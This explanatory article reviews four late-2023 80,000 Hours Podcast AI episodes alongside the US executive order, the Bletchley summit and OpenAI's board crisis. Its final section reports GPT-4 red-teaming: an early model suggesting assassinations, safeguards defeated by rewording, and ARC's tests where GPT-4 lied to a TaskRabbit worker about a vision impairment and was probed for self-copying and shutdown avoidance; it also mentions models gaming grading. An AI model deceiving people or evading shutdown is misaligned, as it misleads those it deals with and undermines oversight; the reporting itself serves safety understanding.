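# The 80,000 Hours Podcast on AI, October to December 2023

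## The podcast and the events of autumn 2023

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a long-form interview show about pressing world problems. The nonprofit that makes it, 80,000 Hours, gives free careers advice to people who want their work to do good, and is named after the number of hours in a typical career. Between October and December 2023, the show released four interviews on artificial intelligence. In the same months, the White House issued a broad executive order on AI, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, who returned to the job within days.

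### The show and its ties

Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, hosted three of the four AI interviews, and Luisa Rodriguez hosted the other. The shortest lasts two hours and 38 minutes and the longest three hours and 44 minutes. Wiblin attributed the faster pace of releases in 2023 to Rodriguez's arrival as second host. At the end of the December episode, his suggestions for listeners who had fallen behind included a second feed, 80k After Hours, which carries 20-minute highlights of each episode. Keiran Harris produced the show, and full transcripts are on its website.

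The size of the podcast's audience is harder to establish. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that total listening time in 2022 was double that of 2020, which measures growth rather than size. In the October interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider*, Collins guessed that the audience leaned towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many people in that movement had worried about dangerous AI for years before ChatGPT appeared, so Collins was not addressing a cross-section of the public.

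AI was still one subject among many. A year earlier, on the page for *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, 80,000 Hours had described the show simply as a podcast about the world's most pressing problems and how to solve them. The eleven numbered interviews from Collins to the December episode also covered alternative proteins, cash transfers, air pollution, laboratory accidents and lead poisoning. 80,000 Hours has since narrowed its main focus to helping people navigate the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines by its ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. 80,000 Hours now describes the podcast as offering conversations about artificial intelligence, and the description names no other problem. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 277 episodes and filed 90 of them under AI.

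In his introduction to the Collins episode, Wiblin disclosed that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation that funds work on AI risk, was one of 80,000 Hours' biggest donors. He was advertising 16 jobs on the foundation's team for global catastrophic risks, and he named four recent guests who worked there or had done so.

The other ties were to OpenAI's board. Tasha McCauley, a member of the board when it fired the chief executive, also sat on the board of Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity that was 80,000 Hours' fiscal sponsor (its legal and financial home) until April 2025. Helen Toner, another member of the OpenAI board, had been a guest on the show in 2019. Wiblin said that neither connection had given him any inside knowledge of the firing. He mentioned them only at the end of a long discussion of the board, about two hours and fifty minutes into the episode.

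Wiblin's remarks show little sign of favouritism towards the two board members, though. He told his guest that the board's silence had baffled him from the start, and spent a good part of the interview listing things OpenAI had done well. A shared outlook is more likely to have influenced the show. Wiblin openly described his own, telling Collins that his interest in extinction risk meant he heard from "an extremely non-representative sample of people".

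### Four interviews and three events

Collins (no. 166) worked on technology strategy as an assistant director in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2021 and 2022. Before that he led research on a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His interview is about how governments see AI and what they might do about it.

The second guest, Ian Morris (no. 168), is a Stanford historian who studies change over tens of thousands of years. His first appearance, in 2022, held the show's record for listening time in an episode's first month. Wiblin invited him back to try out some ideas about whether the long history of economic growth points to another great acceleration, and warned listeners that the topic was a reasonable distance from Morris's specialty. *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) came out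 on 23 October.

On 22 November, 80,000 Hours released episode 173, *Jeff Sebo on digital minds, and how to avoid sleepwalking* (2023), in which Rodriguez interviewed Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University. They discussed digital minds, by which Rodriguez meant artificial beings that can feel joy and pain, and what people would owe them.

Nathan Labenz (no. 176) was the last guest. He founded Waymark, a company that uses AI to make video advertisements, and hosts his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Waymark was an OpenAI customer, so Labenz was able to test GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model, months before its public release.

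On 30 October, the Biden administration issued an executive order on the "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. It set out tasks for federal agencies and reporting duties for developers of the largest models. On 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted other governments, AI companies and researchers at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. On 17 November, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned after several days of negotiation.

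| Date | On the show | In the news |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Wiblin records the Collins interview | OpenAI announces its Superalignment team |
| 12 October | Collins episode comes out | |
| 23 October | Morris episode comes out | |
| 30 October | | US executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 17 November | | OpenAI's board fires Altman |
| 22 November | Sebo episode comes out | |
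| 27 November | Wiblin records the Labenz interview | |
| 22 December | First half of the Labenz interview comes out | |
| January 2024 | Second half comes out (no. 177) | |

The July date for the Collins interview is a fairly safe inference. Wiblin says in the interview that "a few days ago" OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI made that promise in its Superalignment announcement in July.

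About three months passed between the conversation and its release, and much happened in AI policy in that time. Wiblin and Collins mention the British summit as planned for November, and they do not discuss the executive order, which had not yet been issued. When Collins describes who in Washington was responsible for AI, or says that it "remains to be determined" whether Congress will create a new agency, he is describing the summer of 2023. Listeners in October could easily have thought he was describing the weeks just before the order.

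Wiblin interviewed Collins while Collins was between policy jobs, because he thought people in such jobs usually cannot say what they know. Collins had left the White House about six months earlier and was to return within weeks to another role in AI policy. He spoke as a private citizen and said so. A later interview would have been more current, but Collins would have been a serving official by then and probably much less free to talk.

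The Morris and Sebo interviews were hurt less by their timing, because their subjects, long-run history and the moral standing of machines, did not depend on that month's news.

Labenz's episode combines material recorded at three different times. About an hour of it is an extract from The Cognitive Revolution in which Labenz describes his GPT-4 tests. He recorded that while the crisis was still going on, and in it he wonders whether OpenAI's staff will have moved to Microsoft by the time anyone hears him. He published it on 22 November. Wiblin heard it and arranged an interview, quickly by the show's standards, for the 27th, ten days after the firing. By then Altman was back, but the board had still not explained its decision. Wiblin recorded his introduction in December, after more reporting had come out, and admitted that he had not caught up with all of it.

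Wiblin called the slowness of podcasting a "perverse benefit" because he thought tempers had cooled and listeners could try to understand the people involved without first picking a side. That is a fair point about the audience, but the delay did not make the interview better informed. It reached listeners in the fifth week after the firing and reflected what was known ten days after it. In his December introduction, Wiblin warned that Labenz's explanation of the firing was in some tension with what journalists had since reported. Listeners who skip the introduction will miss that warning.

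### Terms the guests use

Much of the discussion of current AI in these episodes is about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model turns text into numbers, then multiplies them, layer after layer, by a very large set of stored numbers called weights to produce an answer. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights. The weights are set by training, for which Labenz lists three inputs: data to learn from, computing power (usually just "compute") to do the arithmetic, and an algorithm that governs how the model learns.

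A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. That level rises quickly. Labenz judged Llama 2 to be roughly as good as GPT-3.5, the model that powered the original ChatGPT. In November 2022, that would have made it the best model the public had seen, but a year later he placed it in the second tier, well behind GPT-4.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is a later stage of training. People rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights so that the model produces more of what the raters like. Labenz stresses that nothing in this procedure distinguishes a good request from a bad one. If raters reward only answers that satisfy the user, the model learns to satisfy any request. A developer who wants the model to turn down dangerous requests has to train it to refuse them, and even then it will answer some harmful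 requests and refuse some innocent ones. Labenz says that Llama 2, for example, could refuse a question about where to get a Coke because it mistook it for a question about drugs.

Developers look for such failures by *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully, usually before release. A tester asks for something the model should refuse. If it refuses, the tester rewords the request, or presents it as part of a story, and tries again. Red-teaming is good at finding faults, but it cannot show that none remain, because nobody can try every wording. The results also depend a lot on how skilled the testers are and how much time they have.

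*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Collins explained the difficulty to Wiblin by comparing it to managing staff. An employer who rewards staff for writing as many reports as possible will get many reports but may get little of the benefit they were meant to provide, because the target left out most of what the employer wanted. Economists call this general problem a principal-agent problem. An AI system trained towards an incomplete target can go wrong in the same way. Collins gave a mild example that had already happened, in which developers trained a system and found that it was racist, although they did not want it to be.

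The guests distinguish that kind of failure, *misalignment*, from *misuse*, in which people use AI for bad ends. Someone who gets a model's help in making a biological weapon is misusing it, and the model may be doing exactly what its user asked. An AI that pursues ends nobody wanted is misaligned, even if everyone around it means well. The remedies also differ, and making a model more obedient may help with misalignment while making misuse worse.

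Either could in principle lead to an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war or pandemic that killed a great many people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Wiblin said he came across the subject constantly and could not tell how people outside his circle saw it, so early in the interview he asked Collins what people in government thought of it.

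## October and November: AI policy, long-run history and digital minds

Collins replied that officials were paying much more attention to AI than they had two years earlier, and that it was now on the mind of almost everyone who worked on biological or cyber threats. In the conversation that Wiblin and Harris published, he explained that the US government had for decades tracked who could make biological and chemical weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it spent heavily on watching terrorist groups as well as states, and Covid made officials think harder about pandemics. AI models that could help someone make a pathogen were another threat for the same people to track.

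Misalignment, by contrast, did not fall under any existing part of government. A standard illustration is the "paperclipper", a hypothetical AI that kills everyone because its only goal is to make paperclips. Collins thought an official who heard about it for the first time would probably not take the speaker very seriously. But the same official would recognise a principal-agent problem, because governments constantly face them with their own agencies and with companies. Collins also accepted Wiblin's comparison to a coup, in which soldiers who hold all the weapons, and whose aims differ from the government's, may decide to take over.

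A manager who sets bad targets can usually see the results, then change the targets or dismiss people. The fear about very capable AI is that its overseers could do neither, so an official who knows only this familiar comparison may prepare for a problem that ordinary supervision can fix. The coup comparison includes that frightening possibility, which probably makes it more accurate and harder to get officials to accept.

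### Stronger states and thin ballots

Apart from extinction, the outcome Collins thought about most was autocratic lock-in, in which AI strengthens autocracies and makes them harder to dislodge. In his account, the number of decisions governments make has grown enormously over the past few centuries, but the guidance they get from citizens has hardly changed, since people vote about as often as they used to and a ballot carries only one or two bits of information. AI could let states monitor, predict and control far more than they do now. The gap between decisions and guidance will widen unless citizens also gain better ways to steer their governments.

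Collins did not expect the United States or Britain to become autocracies in the medium term, but he feared they would miss an opportunity. He imagined software that talks with each citizen about what they want and then combines the answers. The main difficulty he raised was that the losers of an AI-run consultation could always claim that the system had ignored their views, whereas anyone can understand that the candidate with the most votes wins. Wiblin asked who would build it, since a machine could collect everyone's views and then produce whatever result its owner had chosen. Collins replied that counting votes by hand also requires trust, but granted that the problem gets worse as a system gets harder to understand.

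His diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy, though it leaves out the courts, the press and other ways citizens influence a state between elections.

### Whether the US and China are in an arms race

Collins thought this was partly a question of definition. The two countries were well ahead of everyone else in AI research and products, and people in both argued that slowing down would mean losing to the other. But private labs and universities were doing most of the work, and they published much of it. Western labs worried more about each other than about Chinese rivals. The two countries were also each other's leading research partners, and since 2010 their joint work had grown proportionally more than almost any other pair's.

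Wiblin told Collins he had heard the argument that the race was not very hot because the US was years ahead. Collins was wary of this. Chinese researchers had published more papers than American ones for several years, four or five times as many counting those in Chinese. Their average paper drew fewer citations, but China had recently overtaken the US even among the most-cited 1 per cent. Western labs led in large language models, but Collins thought Chinese labs could catch up quickly. One reason was that the field was so open. Another was that recent progress depended on engineering, such as spreading one model across many chips, and big Chinese institutes employed a lot of engineers.

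He once thought the US and its allies would struggle to keep their lead in making chips, but he had come to appreciate how precise the machinery must be and how few countries supply it. Even so, he said, the main disadvantage of using older chips is higher electricity costs. When the US restricted sales of Intel's Xeon chips to hold back Chinese supercomputers, China built a comparable machine with its own chips.

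Paper counts are a weak guide to who can build the best model, and the points about openness and engineering have held up better. By December 2026, the best models whose weights anyone could download were Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones.

Collins also hoped that joint research, and China's own moves to regulate AI, might be a basis for cooperation on safety. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, was less hopeful in *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach* (80,000 Hours, 2025). He argues for "managed competition", with enough guardrails to prevent conflict, and calls the rivalry a chronic condition that no grand bargain can cure. He agrees with Collins that the government had very little to do with building the technology, which is the main reason the arms-race label fits badly.

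### Proposals, and a quarrel over priorities

Collins had four main proposals, and he thought almost everyone could support them:

- Labs and governments should talk to each other more, because they use different language for similar problems.
- Governments should consult the public about a technology that will affect nearly every part of life.
- They should pay for safety and ethics research that companies have too little commercial reason to do.
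- Regulators or independent bodies should set standards for testing models, so that a non-expert can tell when a system is safe to use.

Wiblin favoured consulting the public through something like a jury. He would choose 100 or 1,000 people at random and pay them to study AI full time for months or years, calling experts as witnesses. Collins thought ordinary people could judge quite well which future they would prefer, but found it hard to work out which policies would lead there. He believed a well-run discussion could help with that.

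He praised the voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. Before it, he said, a compliance officer at a mid-sized company looking for guidance would find a thousand papers on AI ethics, including some about a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips. Both men also supported stronger cybersecurity at AI labs and visas for skilled workers, although Collins admitted that the visas might speed up development of more capable AI.

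Agreement of this kind mattered because two groups worried about AI were on bad terms. One, often called the AI ethics camp, concentrates on present harms such as discrimination, and the other on existential risk. Wiblin could not see why they should quarrel, since neither is angry with people who work on cancer. Collins offered two reasons, with low confidence. Some people in the existential-risk camp argue as if nothing else matters, which irritates others competing for the same money and attention. The camps also sometimes want different policies. Someone who fears extinction may prefer a few labs that work closely with the government, while someone who does not will want open research and small companies with access to the best models.

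Wiblin thought the second disagreement depended on the chance of extinction. Favouring openness and speed makes sense if the chance is 1 in 10,000, but seems crazy if it is 1 in 2. Collins partly agreed. He compared the dispute to gun control, where people also trade freedom against safety but have plenty of data on deaths. No estimate of the risk fully answers his other argument, which was that many people in the past believed they were inventing the most important thing ever, and that the world would probably be much worse if societies had set aside their other values each time.

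More discussion may not resolve disagreements about extinction risk. Wiblin mentioned a recent exercise in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records discussed the risk at length, but their views did not converge. Collins wondered whether agreed safety tests would give them a better basis for discussion.

A listener asked whether AI would become a partisan issue in the US. Wiblin's instinct was that it would, though he had no idea which party would take which side. Collins wanted to say no but remembered what had happened with vaccines. His one reason for hope, which he called somewhat depressing, was that both parties agreed on competing with China.

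### The executive order, Bletchley and what followed

Eighteen days after the Collins episode came out, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Its purpose clause mentions discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs as well as national security, so it covers the worries of both camps.

The duties on AI companies were narrower. A company that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model had to report to the government on the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its red-teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The administration was concerned with models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks, or that could escape human control through deception. The first two concerns are about misuse, and the third is about misalignment, described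 in language an official could accept, much as Collins had advised.

The threshold is harder to reconcile with another of his warnings. He had urged policymakers not to write rules around one research method, because methods change every few years. The threshold measures the size of a training run by counting operations, but a better method could produce a more dangerous model from a smaller run. The order did allow the Commerce Department to revise the figure.

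The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some power to direct private industry. Collins had recalled reading that the act probably could not force labs to do or stop certain research. The administration used the act only to demand information.

Two days later at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government (2023). The declaration covers deliberate misuse and loss of control, but it is not legally binding. The summit's more lasting results were a new AI Safety Institute to test models and a scientific report on AI risks led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, both of which the government described in a statement to Parliament. The institute grew out of the £100 million taskforce whose value, Collins had said, would depend on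 how well the government ran it.

SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported plans for further summits in South Korea and France. Seoul hosted one in May 2024. Paris hosted another in February 2025, and the US and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. New Delhi followed in February 2026. The French and Indian hosts dropped "safety" from the title, calling the Paris meeting an "action" summit and the New Delhi one an "impact" summit. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

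President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed his own order, which provides for voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models but does not introduce licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

This has been less voluntary in practice. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

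States have passed binding rules. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits come closest to the outside checks Collins wanted, although auditing a developer is still quite different from giving ordinary users a label they can read.

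Collins's judgement that security was the way to get a government's attention has held up best. Both presidents acted on it, and so did Britain when it renamed its institute. He was also right when he told Wiblin that in an emergency the government would at first be confused about which power to use against a dangerous lab, but would find one. It later used export controls, an odd tool for the purpose, to pull a model off the market.

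His hope that safety and ethics could share a growing budget looks weaker now that Britain has decided to drop bias from the institute's work. He and Wiblin were each roughly half right about partisanship. Trump revoked Biden's order as soon as he could, and the three states with the strictest laws all have Democratic governors, but both parties have wanted the government to examine the most powerful models for national security reasons.

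### Morris and the 5,000-point century

Morris came to study the future by accident, through an index of social development he had built to compare East and West over thousands of years. The index scores societies on measures such as the energy they capture and the size of their largest city. The score rose by about 900 points between the last ice age and today. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he says that if recent trends continue, the score will reach about 5,000 within a century, which he thinks would transform what it means to be human.

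That projection needs growth of only about 1.7 per cent a year. It does not amount to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI. Wiblin supplied a further step in the argument for an explosion. Growth sped up when people took up farming and again when they industrialised, so it might speed up a third time. A world economy that grows at 3.5 per cent a year is about 30 times larger after a century. If the rate tripled to 10.5 per cent, the economy would be about 22,000 times larger. Morris agreed that growth has accelerated over the long run.

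One objection is that nobody has good data on the distant past. Morris reasonably replies that the differences are too big for the errors to matter. An American today uses about 230,000 kilocalories of energy a day, counting fuel as well as food. Morris estimates that the earliest modern humans used 4,000 to 6,000. If they had used anything like the modern figure, archaeologists would have found the remains of buildings like skyscrapers.

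Extrapolating from the record is much harder to defend. Two earlier accelerations are a very small sample, and the result depends on the starting date. Growth has sped up over the past 10,000 years, but Wiblin pointed out that many economists see it slowing over the past century. New ideas take more and more researchers to find, and falling birth rates will mean fewer researchers.

Morris replied that standing still is impossible, because a world that went on burning fossil fuels without inventing anything new would collapse. That is a good argument against stability, but it supports collapse as much as explosion. Wiblin conceded that one may first have to decide how soon machines will be able to do research. If so, the long-run record adds little to the case for an intelligence explosion, which rests mostly on the forecast about AI.

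### Sebo and the one-in-1,000 threshold

Sebo developed his argument with the philosopher Robert Long. Its first premise is that people have a moral duty to give some weight to the interests of any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain. Drunk driving is wrong even when the chance of killing someone is only one in 1,000, and Sebo and Long use that figure as their threshold, a choice Sebo calls "semi-arbitrary". The second premise is that by 2030 some AI systems will have at least that chance of being sentient. They conclude that people should give those systems some moral consideration by then.

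To support the second premise, they took a dozen conditions that theories of consciousness treat as necessary, such as having a body or self-awareness. For each, they asked how likely it is to be actually necessary and how likely it is that no AI will meet it by 2030. In the transcript, Sebo says only implausibly sceptical answers bring the overall chance below one in 1,000.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that consciousness requires living cells, which no computer has. Suppose also that eleven other conditions each have a 60 per cent chance of being necessary and a 60 per cent chance of going unmet. An AI then has a 20 per cent chance of getting past the first condition and a 64 per cent chance of getting past each of the others, so its overall chance of being conscious is 0.2 × 0.64^11, or about one in 700. If both 60 per cent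 figures rise to 70, the overall chance falls to about one in 8,000, so the result is more sensitive than Sebo suggests. In his favour, the calculation treats the conditions as independent, but an AI that meets one may well be more likely to meet others, which would raise the overall chance. His own estimate is between one in 100 and one in 50.

The main objection is that such a low threshold would extend moral consideration to too many things. 80,000 Hours warns in *Is understanding the moral status of digital minds a pressing world problem?* that if AI systems have no moral status, worrying about their welfare could be a huge mistake and might even contribute to a catastrophe. Sebo replies that treating a sentient being as an object is generally worse than the reverse, and more likely at present because people profit from it. He adds that giving a being some consideration need not mean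 giving it rights or equal weight, and that one may still save a human from a burning house before an ant.

This first step requires little for a single system. But Sebo also expects that AI systems could one day outnumber insects, and even a tiny weight for each of quintillions of systems would add up to a significant total. He accepts this conclusion but finds it troubling.

For the near term, he asked for research and modest protections, including ones that companies adopt voluntarily. Anthropic introduced one in August 2025, when it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. The company said it was highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, and described the change as a low-cost precaution in case they do.

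## December: Nathan Labenz on testing GPT-4 and on its release

A month after Sebo's interview, Labenz talked about GPT-4, which he had used in 2022, when hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew it existed. He had already described on his own podcast what the model could do, and now he added the story of how he came to leave the testing programme. He recorded it at noon Pacific time on 21 November 2023, according to Cognitive Revolution, hours before OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

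### Two months with an unreleased model

OpenAI was still a small business in 2022, with revenue that Labenz put at $25 million to $30 million. It had so few large customers that it relied on small ones for feedback. Waymark had a record of giving useful comments, so OpenAI gave it early access to the model later named GPT-4. Labenz got the email at midnight and started testing at once. Within days he preferred the model to a search engine, and for many questions he preferred it to a doctor or a lawyer.

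An OpenAI employee asked Labenz whether the model might be useful in knowledge work, and he thought the employee was badly underrating it. The employee explained that earlier models had also seemed important to people at the company, but customers had not always seen their potential. Labenz asked to join a safety review if there was one. OpenAI added him to the red team, and he dropped everything else to work on it.

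The red team disappointed Labenz. It was small, and most members posted little. He thought they were accomplished in their own fields, but that few knew how to get good results from a language model, which in 2022 took some skill in wording requests. One reported no improvement over GPT-3, a model from 2020. For a while Labenz wrote about half the posts in the group's channel. OpenAI gave the testers little guidance and told them not to run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so he entered benchmark questions by hand, one at a time. He concluded that GPT-4 beat the average person at most tasks and came close to experts on routine ones, but did not produce new scientific ideas.

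The first version would do anything Labenz asked. He calls such a model "purely helpful", meaning that it was trained to satisfy any request, even a harmful one. In one test he played an extremist who wanted to slow AI down. After a few exchanges the model proposed assassinations and named possible targets.

RLHF produces a model like this unless the developer adds something. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's March 2023 report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, describes the procedure. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. They also rank several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. The main model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. If the raters preferred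 useful answers, a detailed reply to a dangerous question scores higher than a refusal.

OpenAI told its raters to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. It also used GPT-4 to check answers against written rules, and gave the model it was training extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. The extra reward for refusing has to be large enough that a refusal outscores a harmful answer. For example, if the reward model gave a harmful answer 3 points and a refusal 1 (invented numbers), the bonus would have to exceed 2. OpenAI says it weighted the extra reward to overcome the reward model's unwanted preferences. Labenz thought most people had missed how separate this work is from making a model capable.

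Later in the programme, OpenAI gave the testers a "Safety" version and told them to expect it to refuse unsafe requests. It refused blunt ones but complied after trivial changes of wording. Labenz found this within minutes, yet OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce it.

### A board member who had not tried the model

Labenz did not think GPT-4 was too dangerous to release. He thought it might help someone do something terrible, but not catastrophic. The next model worried him more, because OpenAI's models seemed to be improving much faster than the company's ability to control them. He asked whether OpenAI had a plan for this, and whether a model had to meet any conditions before release. The staff were friendly and assured him there was a plan, but would not tell him what it was. He warned them that he might have to take his concern to someone else.

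Labenz first consulted a few well-connected people in AI, who had heard rumours of the model at most. They advised him to approach OpenAI's board before doing anything public, and put him in touch with a member. The member had seen a demonstration but had not used the model. Labenz remembers the member saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to", but admits that he has gone over the memory so often that it may have changed. A year later, he suspected that lapses like this had led to the board's complaint that Altman had not been candid.

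Another red-teamer had told OpenAI that Labenz was considering going over the staff's heads. The staff called him and removed him from the programme. The board member wrote that Labenz had been guilty of "indiscretions" and would hear no more about the matter.

OpenAI had an ordinary reason to object, since Labenz had discussed an unreleased product with outsiders before he reached the board. But he had warned the staff first, and he then went to the board, which was responsible for overseeing the company. By removing him, OpenAI lost one of its most active testers and gave any other tester who heard about it a reason to keep quiet.

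### Why he changed his mind

Labenz decided to wait and see, and OpenAI's next steps reassured him. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 had finished training in August. He tried all his old prompts on the first day. Users soon found ways round the safeguards, but this took some ingenuity, and he thought ChatGPT was a huge improvement on the Safety version. He also took OpenAI's use of a weaker model as a sign that it wanted to try out its safeguards before releasing the stronger one.

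Labenz wrote to congratulate the team. In a later message he warned that showing testers such a model and telling them nothing could radicalise some of them. OpenAI replied that it had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently.

He also found out that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had whole teams studying GPT-4 whose work he had not seen. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team and joined other developers in promising the White House independent tests before release. That August, Labenz wrote to Wiblin that he found it hard to imagine "a much better game board" for the arrival of human-level AI, because the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all took the risk of extinction seriously. Among the big developers, he worried mainly about Meta.

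Much of this evidence consisted of promises. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into a four-year plan.

One failure that Labenz had reported in 2022 also persisted. He had told the model to play a criminal who tricks someone into revealing personal information, and had made the criminal purpose obvious. The model complied. He repeated the test on each new version and wrote to OpenAI each time. The launch version and the June 2023 update also complied. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, refused the most blatant form of the request but not a milder one. OpenAI thanked him for the feedback but did not answer when he asked whether it could detect such use on a large scale.

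### OpenAI's account of the tests

Labenz is the only source for much of this story, and he took part in the testing for two of the seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. OpenAI reports that it worked with more than 50 outside experts in fields including fairness, alignment, disinformation, chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, economics, law, education and healthcare. It thanks 41 testers by name, including Labenz.

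That number is consistent with his complaint about low engagement, since people can belong to a group and hardly take part. OpenAI chose its testers for their research or experience in particular risks, which may explain why Labenz found so few of them skilled with language models. OpenAI notes that experts struggled to make effective use of the base model, the version before any fine-tuning.

Some of the testing was much more sophisticated than his account suggests. One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, planning syntheses and checking suppliers. The combined system started from a leukaemia drug and found alternative compounds that were on sale.

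According to OpenAI, GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5, but the company also calls its safeguards "brittle in some cases". It had trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests, and used prompts from its red-teamers in the refusal training. The model failed Labenz's test in that same area, which is good evidence that the training left gaps, though one prompt cannot show how many.

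The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, ran the most unusual tests. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help by acquiring money, copying itself to new servers and avoiding shutdown. ARC linked the model to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and pass work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server and hiring people for small jobs.

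In one test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC nonetheless found GPT-4 ineffective at surviving and spreading on its own. It had tested early versions and could not train them further for the task. ARC never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, so the result was less reassuring about that version than about the earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require testing the final model, with further training by ARC.

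### Christiano on scaling policies and timelines

Christiano contributed to both the model's training and its testing. He helped develop RLHF and led OpenAI's language-model alignment team, then left and founded ARC. He appeared on The 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2018 and 2019 but not in 2023, when his work was central to what Labenz described. That autumn he gave a three-hour interview to Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*.

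There he argued for responsible scaling policies. A company with such a policy lists the dangers it fears, decides which test results would show that a danger has become real, and commits to precautions. If it cannot take them, it pauses. ARC Evals, the centre's testing team, set out the basic components of these policies as it prepared to become a separate nonprofit. It later became METR.

Patel wondered whether this would slow down only the most careful companies. Christiano accepted that a company might compromise if its rivals were reckless, but he still thought a written policy was valuable because it lets outsiders compare companies' precautions and gives regulators something to copy. He saw little catastrophic risk in GPT-4, and his priority was to notice when that changed.

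Patel also asked when AI might be able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for capturing a star's energy. Christiano put the chance at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040, but warned that the numbers were "pretty made up". He expected AI to be doing human jobs a couple of years before it could build one.

By November 2026 he was speaking of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Forecasts of a takeover and of a Dyson sphere are not directly comparable, but his concern has clearly become more urgent. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. RLHF has had this weakness from the start, because a reward model only estimates what people want.

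### Whether OpenAI was right to release GPT-4

Labenz used to think OpenAI's case for early release was self-serving. By August 2023 he thought it more likely than not to be right, because of a *compute overhang*, a stock of chips and data large enough that a new method could produce a sudden jump in capability.

His argument starts from the three inputs to training: data, chips and algorithms. Data accumulates because people keep uploading text and video. Chips had accumulated too, at first because of gaming and cryptocurrency. He thinks good algorithms are easy to find. The transformer, the design behind GPT-4, dates from 2017, and a programmer can write a basic version in perhaps 50 lines of code. Researchers were already getting competitive results by scaling up other designs. He thinks that if transformers were banned tomorrow, researchers would soon find a substitute.

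On this view, holding a model back does not keep its abilities out of the world for long. Someone else finds a way to build them later, when more chips and data are available, and the public gets a much stronger system without having used weaker ones. Gradual release lets people learn what can go wrong while the stakes are lower. Labenz's example was ChatGPT, which came out about halfway between the end of GPT-4's training and GPT-4's release.

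The objection is that releases attract money and competitors, so dangerous systems arrive sooner. Wiblin had leaned towards this view in late 2022, and also disliked the precedent of releasing powerful models quickly. OpenAI had evidence for the objection. Before the launch, it asked forecasters with strong records how its choices might affect the pace of AI development and the pressure to race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI, which had already spent six months on safety work, went ahead with the launch.

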